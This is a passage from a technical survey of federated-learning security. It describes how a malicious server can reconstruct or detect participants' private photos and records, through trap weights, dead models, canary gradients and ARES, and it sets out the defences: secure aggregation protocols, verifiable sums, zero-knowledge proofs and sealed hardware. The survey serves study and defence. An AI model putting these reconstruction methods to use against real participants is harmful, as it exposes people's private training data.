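Dividing the first row gives (0.40, 0.43), a blend of the two photos. Dividing the second gives (0.9, 0.5), which is Q, and dividing the difference gives (0.2, 0.4), which is P. In general, with G for a neuron's weight gradient and g for its bias gradient,

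x = (Gᵢ − Gᵢ₊₁) / (gᵢ − gᵢ₊₁)

The formula works only if a photo has the same factor in both neurons. The server ensures this by making the next layer treat all these neurons alike.

The server also needs enough thresholds to separate the photos in a batch. If B photos fall independently into k equally likely intervals, the chance that a given photo has an interval to itself is (1 − 1/k)ᴮ⁻¹. For a batch of 100 photos, that chance is 37% with 100 intervals and 78% with 400. To space the thresholds well, the server must know roughly how brightness varies in the participants' data.

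Boenisch and colleagues measured how many neurons the inserted layer needs to match their own results with trap weights on batches of 100. It needed about 150 for ImageNet, 200 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for MNIST, compared with 1,000 for trap weights. The inserted layer is more efficient but much easier to notice, since image networks do not normally begin with a fully connected layer of identical neurons.

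### Amplifying one example

Wen and colleagues (2022) aimed to recover one example rather than the whole batch. Their server alters the last layer so that one example produces a large gradient and the others small ones. Suppose the target's gradient has length 100 and each of the other 99 gradients has length 0.01. The sum of those 99 has length at most 0.99, so the participant's average is almost exactly the target's gradient divided by 100. The server then reconstructs the example by gradient matching, which means adjusting a random image until it produces the same gradient.

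This attack recovers only one example at a time. Boenisch and colleagues add that it sets many parameters in the last layer to zero, which is easy to detect, and that it needs many updates from the same participant, although a phone in a large federation may take part only a few times. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that the server also needs a dataset similar to the participant's.

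Gong and colleagues compared this attack with others on a small convolutional network. They measured image quality by PSNR, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

At 20 decibels (dB), the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, and at 40 dB it is 1%. For batches of 32 to 256, the amplified images scored only 12 to 13 dB, an error of nearly a quarter of the range. However, Gong and colleagues were testing a rival's method, which may do better under the conditions its designers intended.

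### Different models for different participants

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update, but its security proofs treat the updates as fixed inputs. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) pointed out that the server can influence the updates by sending each participant a different model.

In the first attack, gradient suppression, the server sends the target the normal model and everyone else a "dead" one. It sets the dead model's weights to zero and its biases to zero or less, so ReLU always outputs zero and the gradient is zero whatever the data. In the earlier example, participants A, B and C had updates of 3, 5 and 2 and pairwise masks of 10, −4 and 7. If B and C receive dead models, their updates become 0.

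| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 10 − 4 | 9 |
| B | 0 | − 10 + 7 | −3 |
| C | 0 | + 4 − 7 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The masks still cancel, and the total is A's update. The attack also works with federated averaging. The n − 1 other participants return the dead model unchanged, so the server subtracts n − 1 copies of it from the sum to get the target's trained model. Adding more participants does not weaken the attack, but the server needs one round for each target. The server cannot suppress the bias gradient of the last layer this way, but Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images without that gradient.

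Boenisch and colleagues suggest sending trap weights to the target instead of the normal model, so that the server can extract more examples from the isolated update.

Participants who receive dead models can easily notice that their gradients are all zero, while the target receives a normal model and notices nothing. If those participants refuse to take part, too few remain for the server to unmask the sum. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier attack, the canary gradient, which reveals only whether the target's batch contains a particular photo.

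1. The server trains part of the network so that one channel gives a positive value for that photo and a negative value for other images.
2. It sends this version to the target.
3. It sends everyone else a version in which the two parameters controlling that channel are zero, so their gradients for those two parameters are also zero.
4. It reads these two entries in the securely aggregated sum. Any value other than zero must come from the target.

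They tested the canary on ResNet20, a standard image network, with 50 target photos from each of three datasets. It never missed a photo that was present. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 and stayed above 96% in the worst setting. Images that resembled the target caused the errors. Two parameters made up about 0.0007% of the network, and honest gradients contain many zeros, particularly late in training, so the other participants have little chance of noticing. The server needs images of the same general kind to train the canary.

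A protocol can block both attacks by preventing the server from reading the sum of the participants' updates unless everyone received the same model. This would not stop a server from sending the same trap weights to everyone, but summing the updates would then obscure most of what those weights reveal.

### Membership inference by the server

A server that can read individual updates has a simpler way to look for one photo. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, built a detector from a handful of neurons. The server runs the photo through the first layers of the network and notes the largest values it produces, η₁ to η₄. It then sets the remaining layers to compute

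b = ReLU(ε − Σₘ |aₘ − ηₘ|)

where a₁ to a₄ are the values that a training photo produces at the same places. The parameter ε starts at 0.001. If the four values differ from the target's by more than 0.001 in total, b is zero and training leaves ε unchanged. If the photo is in the data, training changes ε, and the server can read the change in the returned model.

They trained a small convolutional network on four image datasets, with one participant holding between 32 and 8,192 images in batches of 32. The participant held the photo in half of the 400 runs for each setting, and the server always judged correctly whether it did, even after four passes over 4,096 images. The server needed only one round, whereas the malicious participant that Nasr and colleagues tested observed five and was still often wrong. Occasional false alarms in earlier trials came from duplicate or nearly identical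 images, including 82 exact duplicates in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos.

The server has to know the participant's training settings, such as the batch size. It usually does, because the company that runs the server often also writes the software on the participant's phone. The server does not disguise the attack. Most of the other weights in the altered layers are zero, so the model is useless for its official task in that round.

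### Attacks that are harder to spot

Later attacks avoid one or more of these giveaways. In SEER, an attack by Garov and colleagues (2024), the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. As Diana and colleagues explain, the trained model covertly amplifies one example's gradient, and the decoder turns the result back into an image. The server needs an auxiliary dataset to train both.

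*MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attacks federated transfer learning, in which the server pretrains most of the network on public data and participants train only the last few layers. The participants' updates contain gradients for those layers alone, so dividing the gradients gives the features that the network computed from a photo rather than the photo itself. During pretraining, the server therefore trains the first part of the network so that photos that look different have clearly different features, and trains the last layers so that few examples activate each neuron. It can then isolate an example's features and search for an image that produces them.

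With 512 neurons, the server isolated the features of about 80% of the examples in a batch of eight and 26% to 37% of those in a batch of 512. For batches of up to 32 CIFAR-10 photos and eight ImageNet photos, the reconstructions were recognisable but not exact, with an average PSNR between 17 and 25 dB, depending on the network. Other attacks that also avoided conspicuous changes stayed below 15 dB. The server needs public data reasonably similar to the private data, although a network trained on ImageNet also worked for celebrity faces. Dabholkar and colleagues tested one participant at a time, without secure aggregation.

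Gong and colleagues' ARES keeps the agreed architecture and instead uses a fully connected layer that the network already has. The server applies graded thresholds there and recovers the activations h, the values entering that layer. It then has to work back to the image x. This is possible because images compress well. As in a JPEG file, x = Ψα, where Ψ is a fixed set of wave patterns and most entries of α are close to zero. The server looks for the α that minimises

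‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖₂

The first term, the sum of the absolute values of α, favours solutions with few non-zero entries. The second requires the image to reproduce h. The server fills the first layer's parameters, W and b, with random numbers, and μ roughly corrects for the effect of ReLU.

On a four-layer convolutional network with batches of 32, ARES reconstructed images practically exactly, with an average PSNR of 105 dB for ImageNet and 92 dB for CIFAR-10. Trap weights reached only about 13 dB in the same test. They rely on inputs that are never negative, but Gong and colleagues centred the inputs around zero, as is common, so ReLU discarded about half of them. With batches of 256, the ARES average fell to 42 dB for ImageNet. This average is hard to interpret because exact images have a very high PSNR. It would be 42 dB if, for example, 30% of the images had a PSNR of 110 dB and the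 rest had 13 dB.

ARES can also get past secure aggregation if the server sends each participant a different model. Gong and colleagues gave each of ten participants its own three working filters and set all the other filters to zero, which kept the participants' gradients separate in the sum. The average PSNR was 52 dB for a combined batch of 640. When participants take several local steps, the server has to estimate the gradient from the total change in the model. Gong and colleagues tested this only with batches of eight, where ARES achieved about twice the PSNR of Fowl and colleagues' method on a convolutional network.

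An attacker does not normally have the originals to check its reconstructions against. People can recognise when two photos have been blended, but a blend of two rows in a table can look like a real record. For example, a 30-year-old who earns $40,000 and a 50-year-old who earns $80,000 blend into a plausible 40-year-old who earns $60,000. Diana and colleagues' attack of April 2026 addresses this problem. Like Fowl and colleagues' attack, it uses thresholds to divide the data into slices, but it adds an algebraic test that certifies when a slice holds exactly one record. The server then stops refining that slice and uses further rounds to search the others. The attack recovers the value the model should predict as well as the inputs. In tests on tabular data with large batches, it recovered whole records exactly, in cases where earlier attacks failed or gave no way to confirm success.

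| Attack | Network | Local training | Data the server needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap weights | a fully connected ReLU layer that receives non-negative inputs | several passes, if the whole network is fully connected | a small batch, or images leaked in an earlier round |
| MAUI | the server pretrains it and participants train only the last layers | one step | a large public dataset similar to the private one |
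| ARES | a fully connected layer, which may come after convolutional ones | one step, or several with small batches | none for images, which must be normalised and compress well |
| Diana and colleagues' verifiable attack | a fully connected ReLU layer at the front | one step on all of the participant's data | only the range of each feature |

### Inspecting the model

A participant can look for suspicious parameters before it trains. Dabholkar and colleagues propose a test based on entropy, which measures how varied a set of weights is. The participant sorts the weights of a layer or filter into very narrow bins, one millionth wide, and computes

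H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m

where pᵢ is the share of weights in bin i and m is the number of weights. H is 1 if all the weights differ and 0 if they are all the same. A filter that passes an image through unchanged might contain one 1 and eight 0s, which gives H = 0.16. In a small convolutional network, ordinary trained layers scored above 0.99, while layers with identical neurons or pass-through filters scored below 0.5. Networks with random initial weights raised no alarm, and neither did MAUI, whose weights come from training.

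The test takes little computation and should catch several of the attacks described above. It would probably catch ARES, which leaves the architecture unchanged but still uses identical neurons and pass-through filters. It should also catch dead models and Pichler and colleagues' detector, which contain long runs of equal values. Trap weights in a fully connected network would probably pass because their values are all different. However, every positive trap weight is s times the size of some negative one. A participant could find this pattern by sorting the positive and negative weights separately, but the server could hide it by adding a little noise.

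Boenisch and colleagues doubt that inspecting the model can ever show conclusively whether the server has altered it. A participant cannot see the others' data, so it cannot tell whether honest training could have produced the model it received. In a large federation, it may receive the model only once and have nothing to compare it with. A sudden drop in accuracy would be a warning sign, but a participant with unusual data may get poor results from an unaltered model too. They argued these points without testing a detector.

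Hiding the attack also makes the model less accurate. MAUI's version of ResNet-50 classified only 61% of ImageNet photos correctly, which is low for that network, so participants who know what accuracy to expect might question the result.

### Larger batches and local noise

Participants can reduce the leak without having to detect an attack, by using larger batches or averaging several batches before sending an update. They can also choose networks that compress their inputs or use a version of ReLU that never outputs exactly zero. But the server usually chooses the network and often the batch size. Altering the training images, for example by distorting them, did little to stop ARES, which recovered altered CIFAR-10 images at 87 dB.

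Noise gives a formal privacy guarantee, but a malicious server responsible for adding it can leave it out. If each of M participants adds noise of full strength σ instead, the sum contains noise of strength σ√M. With 100 participants, this is ten times as much as an honest server would have added, which reduces accuracy. Participants can also each add only about σ/√M and rely on secure aggregation to hide the individual updates. But if the server still obtains one of the 100 updates, that update has only about a tenth of the intended noise.

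Gradient suppression does not remove the other participants' noise, because participants whose altered models produce zero gradients still add noise to them. The differential privacy guarantee therefore still holds unless some participants collude with the server and leave out their share of the noise. Pasquini and colleagues note that the target still loses its anonymity, because the server knows that any information in the sum came from the target.

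Dabholkar and colleagues measured how local noise affects MAUI, using batches of eight CIFAR-10 photos. The table shows the share of photos that the server reconstructed successfully at different privacy budgets ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its structural similarity to the original exceeded a threshold. The threshold is printed as 3.0 but is presumably 0.3, since structural similarity cannot exceed 1.

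| Privacy budget ε | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | ShuffleNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 71% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 42% | 67% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A privacy budget of 1,000 or more gives no useful theoretical guarantee, but a budget of 1,000 still made the server's attack considerably less successful. At 10, the attack failed, but Dabholkar and colleagues report that small budgets also made the gradients too inaccurate for useful training. The ARES attack withstood noise better in Gong and colleagues' test with ImageNet batches of 32, where the reconstructed images had a PSNR of about 20 dB at ε = 10. They used a different kind of noise, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they also found that stronger noise significantly reduced accuracy. Neither group tested how well noise works with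 thousands of participants, where more of it would average out.

To withstand the noise, MAUI's server trained the model's last layers on wrong labels so that participants' photos produced large gradients of similar size. Participants can easily notice a model that gets most of their own photos wrong, so noise can help them detect the attack even when it does not stop it.

### Motive and opportunity

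One objection to this research is that a company running federated learning has no reason to attack its own users and a lot to lose if someone finds out. In many systems the company also writes the app, so it could upload users' data with a few lines of code instead of altering the model. Any check on the model would be part of the same app, so it would protect users from an intruder on the server but not from the company.

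The server is a more serious threat where participants control their own software, as hospitals often do, or where outside experts can inspect the app but not the server. Its operator may also have motives other than profit. Pichler and colleagues imagine a kidnapping investigation in which police have a photo of the victim and ask a phone manufacturer which customer has the same photo. The manufacturer could find out after one round of training, without the photo leaving the customer's phone. Boenisch and colleagues mention the risk of rogue employees. Someone who intercepts the traffic between the server and a participant could also mount the same attacks.

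Gong and colleagues add that an attacker may need to control the server only briefly. One round is enough for trap weights, gradient suppression and Pichler and colleagues' detector. If an intruder sent trap weights to 1,000 participants with 100 photos each, in a system without secure aggregation, it would obtain about 46,000 photos at the rate Boenisch and colleagues measured for ImageNet, before anyone had a second model to compare with the first. If the system used secure aggregation and the intruder used gradient suppression, it would get one participant's update per round, and it could not count on a particular person taking part in that round.

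The stealthier attacks often need more time. MAUI requires control over the pretraining, the canary gradient must be trained beforehand, and the verifiable attack takes several rounds on the same data. An intruder who controls the server only briefly is therefore more likely to use a conspicuous attack, which a simple check on the participant's device could often stop before training begins. An operator with months to prepare is much harder to catch, but also has the most to lose from exposure. All of these experiments were simulations, so they show what a server could extract, not how often anyone has tried.

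## Cryptographic checks on servers and participants, to 2026

Deposits and ledgers allow misbehaviour to be punished only after someone detects it, whereas cryptographic protocols aim to prevent it or expose it immediately. Some protocols guarantee that the server learns only the sum of the participants' updates. Others let participants verify that the server added the updates correctly, or let the server verify that each update obeys a rule without seeing the update itself. Most protocols offer only one of these guarantees.

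### Agreeing on who dropped out

In secure aggregation, the server unmasks the sum of participants' updates by collecting shares of the pairwise secrets of participants who dropped out and shares of the personal masks of those who stayed. A dishonest server could tell some participants that participant A dropped out and others that A stayed, collect both kinds of shares for A, and unmask A's update. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues designed a variant of their protocol to prevent this attack by actively dishonest servers.

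1. Each participant registers a signing key in a public directory.
2. Participants sign the keys from which they derive their masks, so the server cannot substitute its own.
3. After collecting the masked updates, the server sends everyone a list of those who stayed. Each participant signs the list it received.
4. The server passes the signatures on. A participant reveals its shares only if at least t participants have signed the same list, where t is also the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret.

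Without the directory, the server could play the part of everyone except A, receive all of A's shares and rebuild both masks.

Suppose there are ten participants, t is 7, and three of them collude with the server. To unmask A, the server needs seven signatures on a list that includes A and seven on a list that leaves A out, or 14 in all. The seven honest participants sign one list each and the three colluders sign both, which makes only 13. A fourth colluder would bring the total to 14. In general, with n participants of whom c collude, the protocol is safe if

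2t > n + c

It can therefore tolerate just under a third of the participants colluding with the server, provided t is just over two thirds of n.

The guarantee covers only privacy. A malicious participant can still send malformed messages that make the round fail, and the protocol does not identify who sent them. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the performance of only the honest-but-curious version, but they expected the signatures to add little overhead. With 1,000 participants and updates of 100,000 entries, each participant needed 1.7 seconds of computation. The server needed 4.9 seconds if everyone stayed but almost seven minutes if 30% dropped out, because it had to regenerate the masks between each missing participant and each remaining one.

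### Fewer neighbours and reusable secrets

In that protocol, every participant exchanges keys and shares with every other. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, let each participant exchange them with only a random set of neighbours. With 10,000 participants, 300 neighbours each are enough to guarantee that the protocol sums a participant's update with at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of the participants are corrupt and another 5% drop out. The guarantee assumes that the server behaves honestly while it passes on the participants' keys, or that a trustworthy directory supplies them.

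*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this protocol can give a malicious server more than one sum. With 5,000 participants, of whom 20% are corrupt and 20% drop out, the server can learn separate sums for two groups. Flamingo guarantees that the server learns only one sum, which in this case includes at least 3,000 participants.

Flamingo also avoids exchanging new keys in every round. Each pair of participants keeps one long-term secret and derives a new mask from it and the round number. A small group of participants, the decryptors, helps the server remove the masks, so everyone else can send one message and leave. Before helping, the decryptors sign the list of who stayed, and each goes ahead only if two thirds of the group have signed the same list. With 60 decryptors, the honest ones who are present must reach 40 signatures without help from the colluders, so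 fewer than 20 in total may be absent or colluding.

Reusing secrets makes a new attack possible. The server could request A's pairwise masks from one round, claiming A had dropped out, then later request A's personal mask for the same round under a different round number. Flamingo therefore attaches the round number to everything the decryptors decrypt or sign. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Flamingo computed ten sums three times as fast as the 2020 protocol. Training a network to recognise handwritten characters took about 40 minutes instead of three and a half hours.

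More recent protocols reduce the waiting further. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) lets participants send a single message without waiting for one another. *DisAgg* (2026) instead has a small committee of participants add up the updates.

The protocols assume limits on collusion but cannot check any of them. A directory stops the server from impersonating a registered phone, but it does not stop the operator from registering 10,000 phones of its own. If the company that runs the server also controls registration, participants have to trust it not to do this, and the proofs protect them mainly against an intruder who cannot add entries to the directory.

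### How correct sums can leak

A server that learns only the sum of participants' updates in each round can sometimes work out an individual update by combining sums from several rounds. Suppose A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 2, and their updates hardly change between rounds. If A and B take part in one round, A and C in another, and B and C in a third, the server learns sums of about 8, 5 and 7. It can then estimate A's value as (8 + 5 − 7)/2 = 3. *Securing Secure Aggregation*, by So, Ali and colleagues, argues that protocols designed to protect a single round can leak a great deal over many.

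Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Lam and colleagues that separates sums in this way. It requires the server to send the same model in every round, participants to train on the same data each time, and the server to know who took part. Ten hospitals that train together for months are much more exposed than phones in a very large federation, most of which take part only once.

The server can also learn a target's update from a single sum by giving participants different models, so that everyone except the target returns zeros. Participants can block this by deriving their masks from both the shared secret and a hash of the model they received. Two participants' masks then cancel only if they received the same model, so the sum stays masked if the server sends them different ones.

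In this example of the attack, A receives the normal model, while B and C receive a dead one. All sums are modulo 100, and the example omits the personal masks.

| Participant | Update | Masks from the secret and the model's hash | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 10 − 4 | 9 |
| B | 0 | − 63 + 45 | 82 |
| C | 0 | − 28 − 45 | 27 |
| Total | 3 | | 18 |

B and C still share the mask 45, which cancels. A's masks do not cancel, because A added 10 for B while B subtracted 63, and A added −4 for C while C subtracted 28. The total is 18, and the server cannot recover A's value of 3 from it without knowing the masks.

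This check adds almost no overhead, but Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) note in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that it does not detect a server that sends the same altered model to everyone. They add that it rules out legitimate systems that give participants different models, for example because the models are personalised or the participants train at different times.

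### Withholding entries with few contributors

Suimon and colleagues instead limit what the server can read from the sum. Many attacks on secure aggregation depend on entries where only one participant contributes a nonzero value. Their protocol, which extends Flamingo, reveals an entry of the sum only if at least t participants contributed to it.

1. Each participant sets very small entries of its update to zero and sends the server a list of the positions that remain.
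2. At those positions only, it adds an extra mask that it shares with the decryptors.
3. The server adds the masked updates and forwards the lists to the decryptors.
4. The decryptors count the contributors at each position. Where there are at least t, they send the server the sum of the extra masks. Elsewhere they send nothing.

Suppose t is 2 and there is one decryptor. Only A contributes to the first entry, with a value of 3 and an extra mask of 20. A and B contribute 1 and 4 to the second entry, with extra masks of 31 and 12. Once the ordinary masks are gone, the server has 23 and 48. The decryptor sends nothing for the first entry and 43 for the second, which the server subtracts from 48 to get the correct sum of 5.

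The server might falsely claim that B contributed to the first entry too. The decryptor would then add B's mask for that position, say 57, to A's 20 and send 77. But B never added 57 to its update, so the server would get 23 − 77 = −54, from which it cannot learn A's 3. The decryptors therefore do not have to verify the lists. Colluding participants, however, can add masks wherever the server chooses, so the threshold has to allow for them. If up to 25 of 256 participants may collude and an entry should have at least ten honest contributors, the decryptors must require at least 35 contributors.

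Suimon and colleagues tested updates of 5 million entries with 256 participants and 40 decryptors, and applied the extra masks to the 10% of entries that attacks are most likely to target. This added 1.6 seconds of computation for someone acting as both participant and decryptor, and 6.0 seconds for the server. Masking 40% of the entries took a participant up to 6.4 times as long as running Flamingo alone.

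The model also cannot learn from the entries the decryptors withhold. In an MNIST test with 100 participants, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point when everyone had similar data. It fell by up to five points when each participant had only two of the ten digits and the threshold was 20 or 30, because participants with different data tend to change different parameters.

The protocol hides the values but shows the server and the decryptors which entries each participant changed. Suimon and colleagues accept this because they aim to prevent data reconstruction, and they acknowledge that positions can reveal properties of the data. This disclosure is a serious weakness against the canary attack, which plants two parameters to detect a particular photo. The target's list of positions would show whether the photo was present, as long as the gradients were large enough not to be rounded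 to zero.

### Checking the sum with a linear hash

None of these protocols shows that the server used the sum it obtained. Verifiable aggregation gives participants a way to check.

The main tool is a linear hash, which turns a long update into one short number and lets anyone combine the hashes of several updates into the hash of their sum. For an update m with d entries,

H(m) = g₁^m₁ · g₂^m₂ · … · g_d^m_d

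where g₁ to g_d are fixed public elements of a group, such as numbers that everyone multiplies modulo a prime. Multiplying two hashes adds the exponents, so H(m) · H(m′) = H(m + m′).

An example with two-entry updates uses g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and arithmetic modulo 23. A's update is (2, 1) and B's is (1, 3).

| | Update | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2² · 3 = 12 |
| B | (1, 3) | 2 · 3³ = 54, or 8 modulo 23 |
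| Correct sum | (3, 4) | 2³ · 3⁴ = 648, or 4 modulo 23 |
| False sum | (4, 4) | 2⁴ · 3⁴ = 1,296, or 8 modulo 23 |

The product of the two hashes is 96, which is 4 modulo 23. It matches the correct sum and exposes the false one.

The check is secure only if the server doesn't know how g₁ and g₂ are related. In this example, 3 equals 2⁸ modulo 23, so adding 8 to the first entry and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the hash unchanged. A server that knew this could pass off (11, 3) as the sum. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can find such relations, but whoever generates the public elements could build one in. Participants can prevent this by deriving the elements from a public text with an ordinary hash function.

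VerifyNet (Xu and colleagues, 2019) combined a hash of this kind with the masks of secure aggregation. A successor, VeriFL, made the amount of verification data independent of the size of the update. Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024) note in *PriVeriFL* that both schemes still need four exchanges of messages per training round. PriVeriFL uses Paillier encryption instead of masks and needs no extra exchange.

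1. Each participant computes the hash of its update and signs both the hash and the number of examples it trained on.
2. It encrypts the update and sends everything to the server.
3. The server adds the encrypted updates, weighted by the numbers of examples, and returns the result with all the hashes and signatures.
4. Participants verify the signatures, decrypt the sum, hash it, and compare this with the combination of the individual hashes.

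The hash is about 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the model. Computing it took 3.9 seconds for a million parameters and 38.9 seconds for 10 million, the largest size Wang and colleagues tested. At the same rate, hashing a model with a billion parameters would take over an hour, and each participant has to compute two hashes per round.

The check catches a server that replaces or miscounts an update, but it cannot show that the server included everyone. PriVeriFL lets the server leave out participants whose messages did not arrive. A participant who is left out can see that its hash is missing, but it cannot prove to the others that the server received its update.

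Pasquini and colleagues add that verifying the sum is meaningless if the server alone computes the next model, because it can ignore the verified sum. Participants must apply the sum to the previous model themselves. If they all start from a model they trust and update it with verified sums, the server also cannot insert trap weights later. A phone that joins partway through training would still need a trustworthy copy of the current model.

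### When a participant helps the server

Wang and colleagues published two versions of PriVeriFL because the first does not protect privacy against collusion. In version A, all participants share one decryption key, which any of them could pass to the server. Version B uses threshold encryption. The table compares both versions with ordinary Paillier encryption for a million parameters on one processor thread, with 120 participants and a threshold of 20 for version B.

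| | Ordinary Paillier | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to transfer | 493 MB | 8 MB | 90 MB |
| Encryption | 8,318 s | 73 s | 74 s |
| Decryption | 2,373 s | 21 s | 858 s |

Requiring all 120 participants to cooperate would raise the decryption time to 4,106 seconds, more than an hour per round. Protection against collusion is therefore by far the slowest part of the system.

Much of the efficiency gain over ordinary Paillier comes from packing many values into each ciphertext and encrypting only the first two decimal places of each parameter, which lets the server read the remaining digits. Wang and colleagues justify this with experiments in which two common attacks on a finished model failed without the first two digits. But a server can learn more from how a model changes, and in the first round it knows the starting model because it supplied it. If a parameter starts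 at 0.07327445 and the server sees that the digits after the second place have become 0.00401234, it can infer that the parameter rose by 0.00073789, assuming the change was small. Such small changes are normal in training, so the server could recover most of a participant's first update exactly and reconstruct training examples from it. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the digits to encrypt separately for each task, but their tests do not cover this attack.

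Threshold encryption also doesn't protect the integrity check, which a single participant colluding with the server can defeat. In the example above, suppose the server wants to pass off (4, 4), with hash 8, as the sum. A's signed hash is 12. B only has to sign 16 instead of its real hash, because 12 · 16 = 192, which is 8 modulo 23. The server then encrypts (4, 4) with the public key and sends it to everyone, and the check succeeds. Neither B nor the server needs to know A's update. PriVeriFL does not require participants to prove that they know an update that matches their hash, and its proof of integrity assumes that participants follow the protocol. Requiring such a proof would stop this attack, but B could still submit any update it liked, as every participant can.

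### Proving that a hidden update is small

In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues considered asking participants for zero-knowledge proofs that all their values lay in the right range, so that they could not submit absurd updates undetected. They concluded that even one such proof would require more resources than the whole protocol.

Within six years, the cost had fallen far enough for researchers to build complete systems around such proofs. They usually prove a limit on one of three measures of size. For the update (0.3, 0, −0.4), these are:

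- **L0**, the number of entries that are not zero: 2.
- **L2**, the ordinary length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- **L∞**, the largest entry, ignoring signs: 0.4.

To prove that a hidden whole number x lies between 0 and 7, a participant commits to three more numbers, b₀, b₁ and b₂. It proves that each is 0 or 1 by showing that b(b − 1) = 0, then proves that x = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂. No number outside the range can be written this way. To prove that an L2 norm is within a limit, the participant proves that the squares of the entries add up to no more than the square of the limit. It also has to limit each entry, because the arithmetic wraps round. With a modulus of 97, for example, an entry of 14 has a square of 196, which wraps round to 2 and could pass the check.

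RoFL and EIFFeL, both from 2021, differ in who checks the proofs. In RoFL, each participant sends commitments and range proofs to the server, which checks them. In EIFFeL, each participant splits its update into secret shares for the other participants, who check the update together without seeing it. EIFFeL therefore allows more elaborate tests than a size limit, but each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) builds the check into a secure aggregation protocol that is more efficient than the one from 2020, and lets the server enforce limits on an update's L0, L2 and L∞ norms.

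A limit on the L2 norm gives the server the same protection as norm bounding without access to the updates, though it rejects updates that are too long instead of shortening them. If honest updates have a length of about 0.5 and the limit is 1, an attacker can no longer multiply a backdoored update by ten. But in a group of ten, the attacker can still move the average by 0.1 in every round, and honest participants' updates may not reverse this if the backdoor does not affect their own data. Ma and colleagues noted that proofs of this kind limit how far a participant can bias the result but cannot rule out every attack, and they considered strong guarantees against malicious updates an open problem.

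### Comparing updates that nobody may read

Filters such as Krum have to compare updates with one another, whereas a size limit applies to each update separately. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to make these comparisons privately, using two servers that do not collude. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. For example, A might split 3 into 40 and −37, and B might split 5 into 62 and −57. Each server subtracts B's part from A's, which gives −22 on the first server and 20 on the second. These add up to −2, the difference between the updates. The servers can use a joint multiplication protocol to compute the squared distance, 4, without either learning −2 or the updates.

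The servers can then apply a distance-based filter almost as if they could see the updates. It is hard to find two servers that will not collude. A company running both would have to isolate them convincingly, and bringing in an outside organisation adds cost and operational risk. Companies have so far generally used one server. Hospitals might find a two-server arrangement easier, since two of them could each run a server, or a regulator could run the second.

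Privacy also makes the filter's mistakes harder to correct. When a server rejects a clinic's update in an ordinary system, someone can inspect the update and find that it looks unusual because the clinic treats a rare disease. If nobody can read the update, the clinic can only appeal by revealing it.

### Proofs of training

A stricter approach requires participants to commit to a dataset and prove that they computed their updates from it by the agreed procedure, starting from the model they received. This proof has to cover every calculation in the training, so it takes far more computation than a proof about the result. For a fully connected model with 10 million parameters, a size limit applies to 10 million numbers, while training with five passes over 600 examples takes about 90 billion multiplications. In 2024, a system named Kaizen generated proofs for an image network with the same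 number of parameters. Each training step, on a batch of 16 images, took about 15 minutes to prove and a fraction of a second to check. At that rate, a participant that takes 300 local steps per round would need about three days to prove each round. Auditing a random sample of steps, as Su and colleagues propose, takes much less work but gives a probability of detection instead of a proof.

The table shows which false updates each kind of proof would stop, assuming the training proof covers all steps and specifies the current model.

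| False update | Proof of limited size | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoored update multiplied by ten | stops it | stops it |
| Random numbers of normal size | lets it through | stops it |
| An old update sent again | lets it through | stops it |
| Small coordinated shifts in every parameter | lets it through | stops it |
| Honest training on mislabelled photos | lets it through | lets it through |
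| Training on imitations, as in the GAN attack | lets it through | lets it through |

Faster proofs would not change the last two rows, because neither kind of proof can show that the data are genuine. That assurance has to come from outside the calculation. For instance, a scanner could sign every image it takes, and the hospital could prove that all its training images carry valid signatures. This would exclude generated images unless someone extracted the scanner's key or scanned a fake. It would not help with the labels, which usually come from a person. Two doctors could sign each label, but the proof would then show only that both had signed the same diagnosis.

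## Systems in operation: sealed hardware with public logs, and open networks paid in tokens

Proofs of training are slow because the checker relies on mathematics alone. A trusted execution environment is much faster, but the checker has to trust the company that made the processor. The processor encrypts the memory in which a program runs, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. It also signs a report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program. Anyone with the source code can build the program, hash it and compare the two hashes.

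Meta and Google have both built systems that use sealed hardware on their servers to process data from phones. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes Meta's system, in which a phone sends data only if the hash of the running program matches the one published with the source code. Google's system also restricts what can happen to the data after the upload. Neither system depends on paying participants. Payment has been tried on open networks, where strangers earn tokens for helping to train language models. These networks mostly use public text, so they test whether incentives deter careless or false work, but not whether private records stay protected.

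### An upload from phone to result

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe Google's design in *Confidential Federated Computations*. It centres on a key service that runs in sealed hardware and holds the keys to everything phones upload. They call this service a ledger because it records how the data are used, but it is not a blockchain.

1. The phone receives an encryption key, an attestation from the key service, and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data and how often they may do so.
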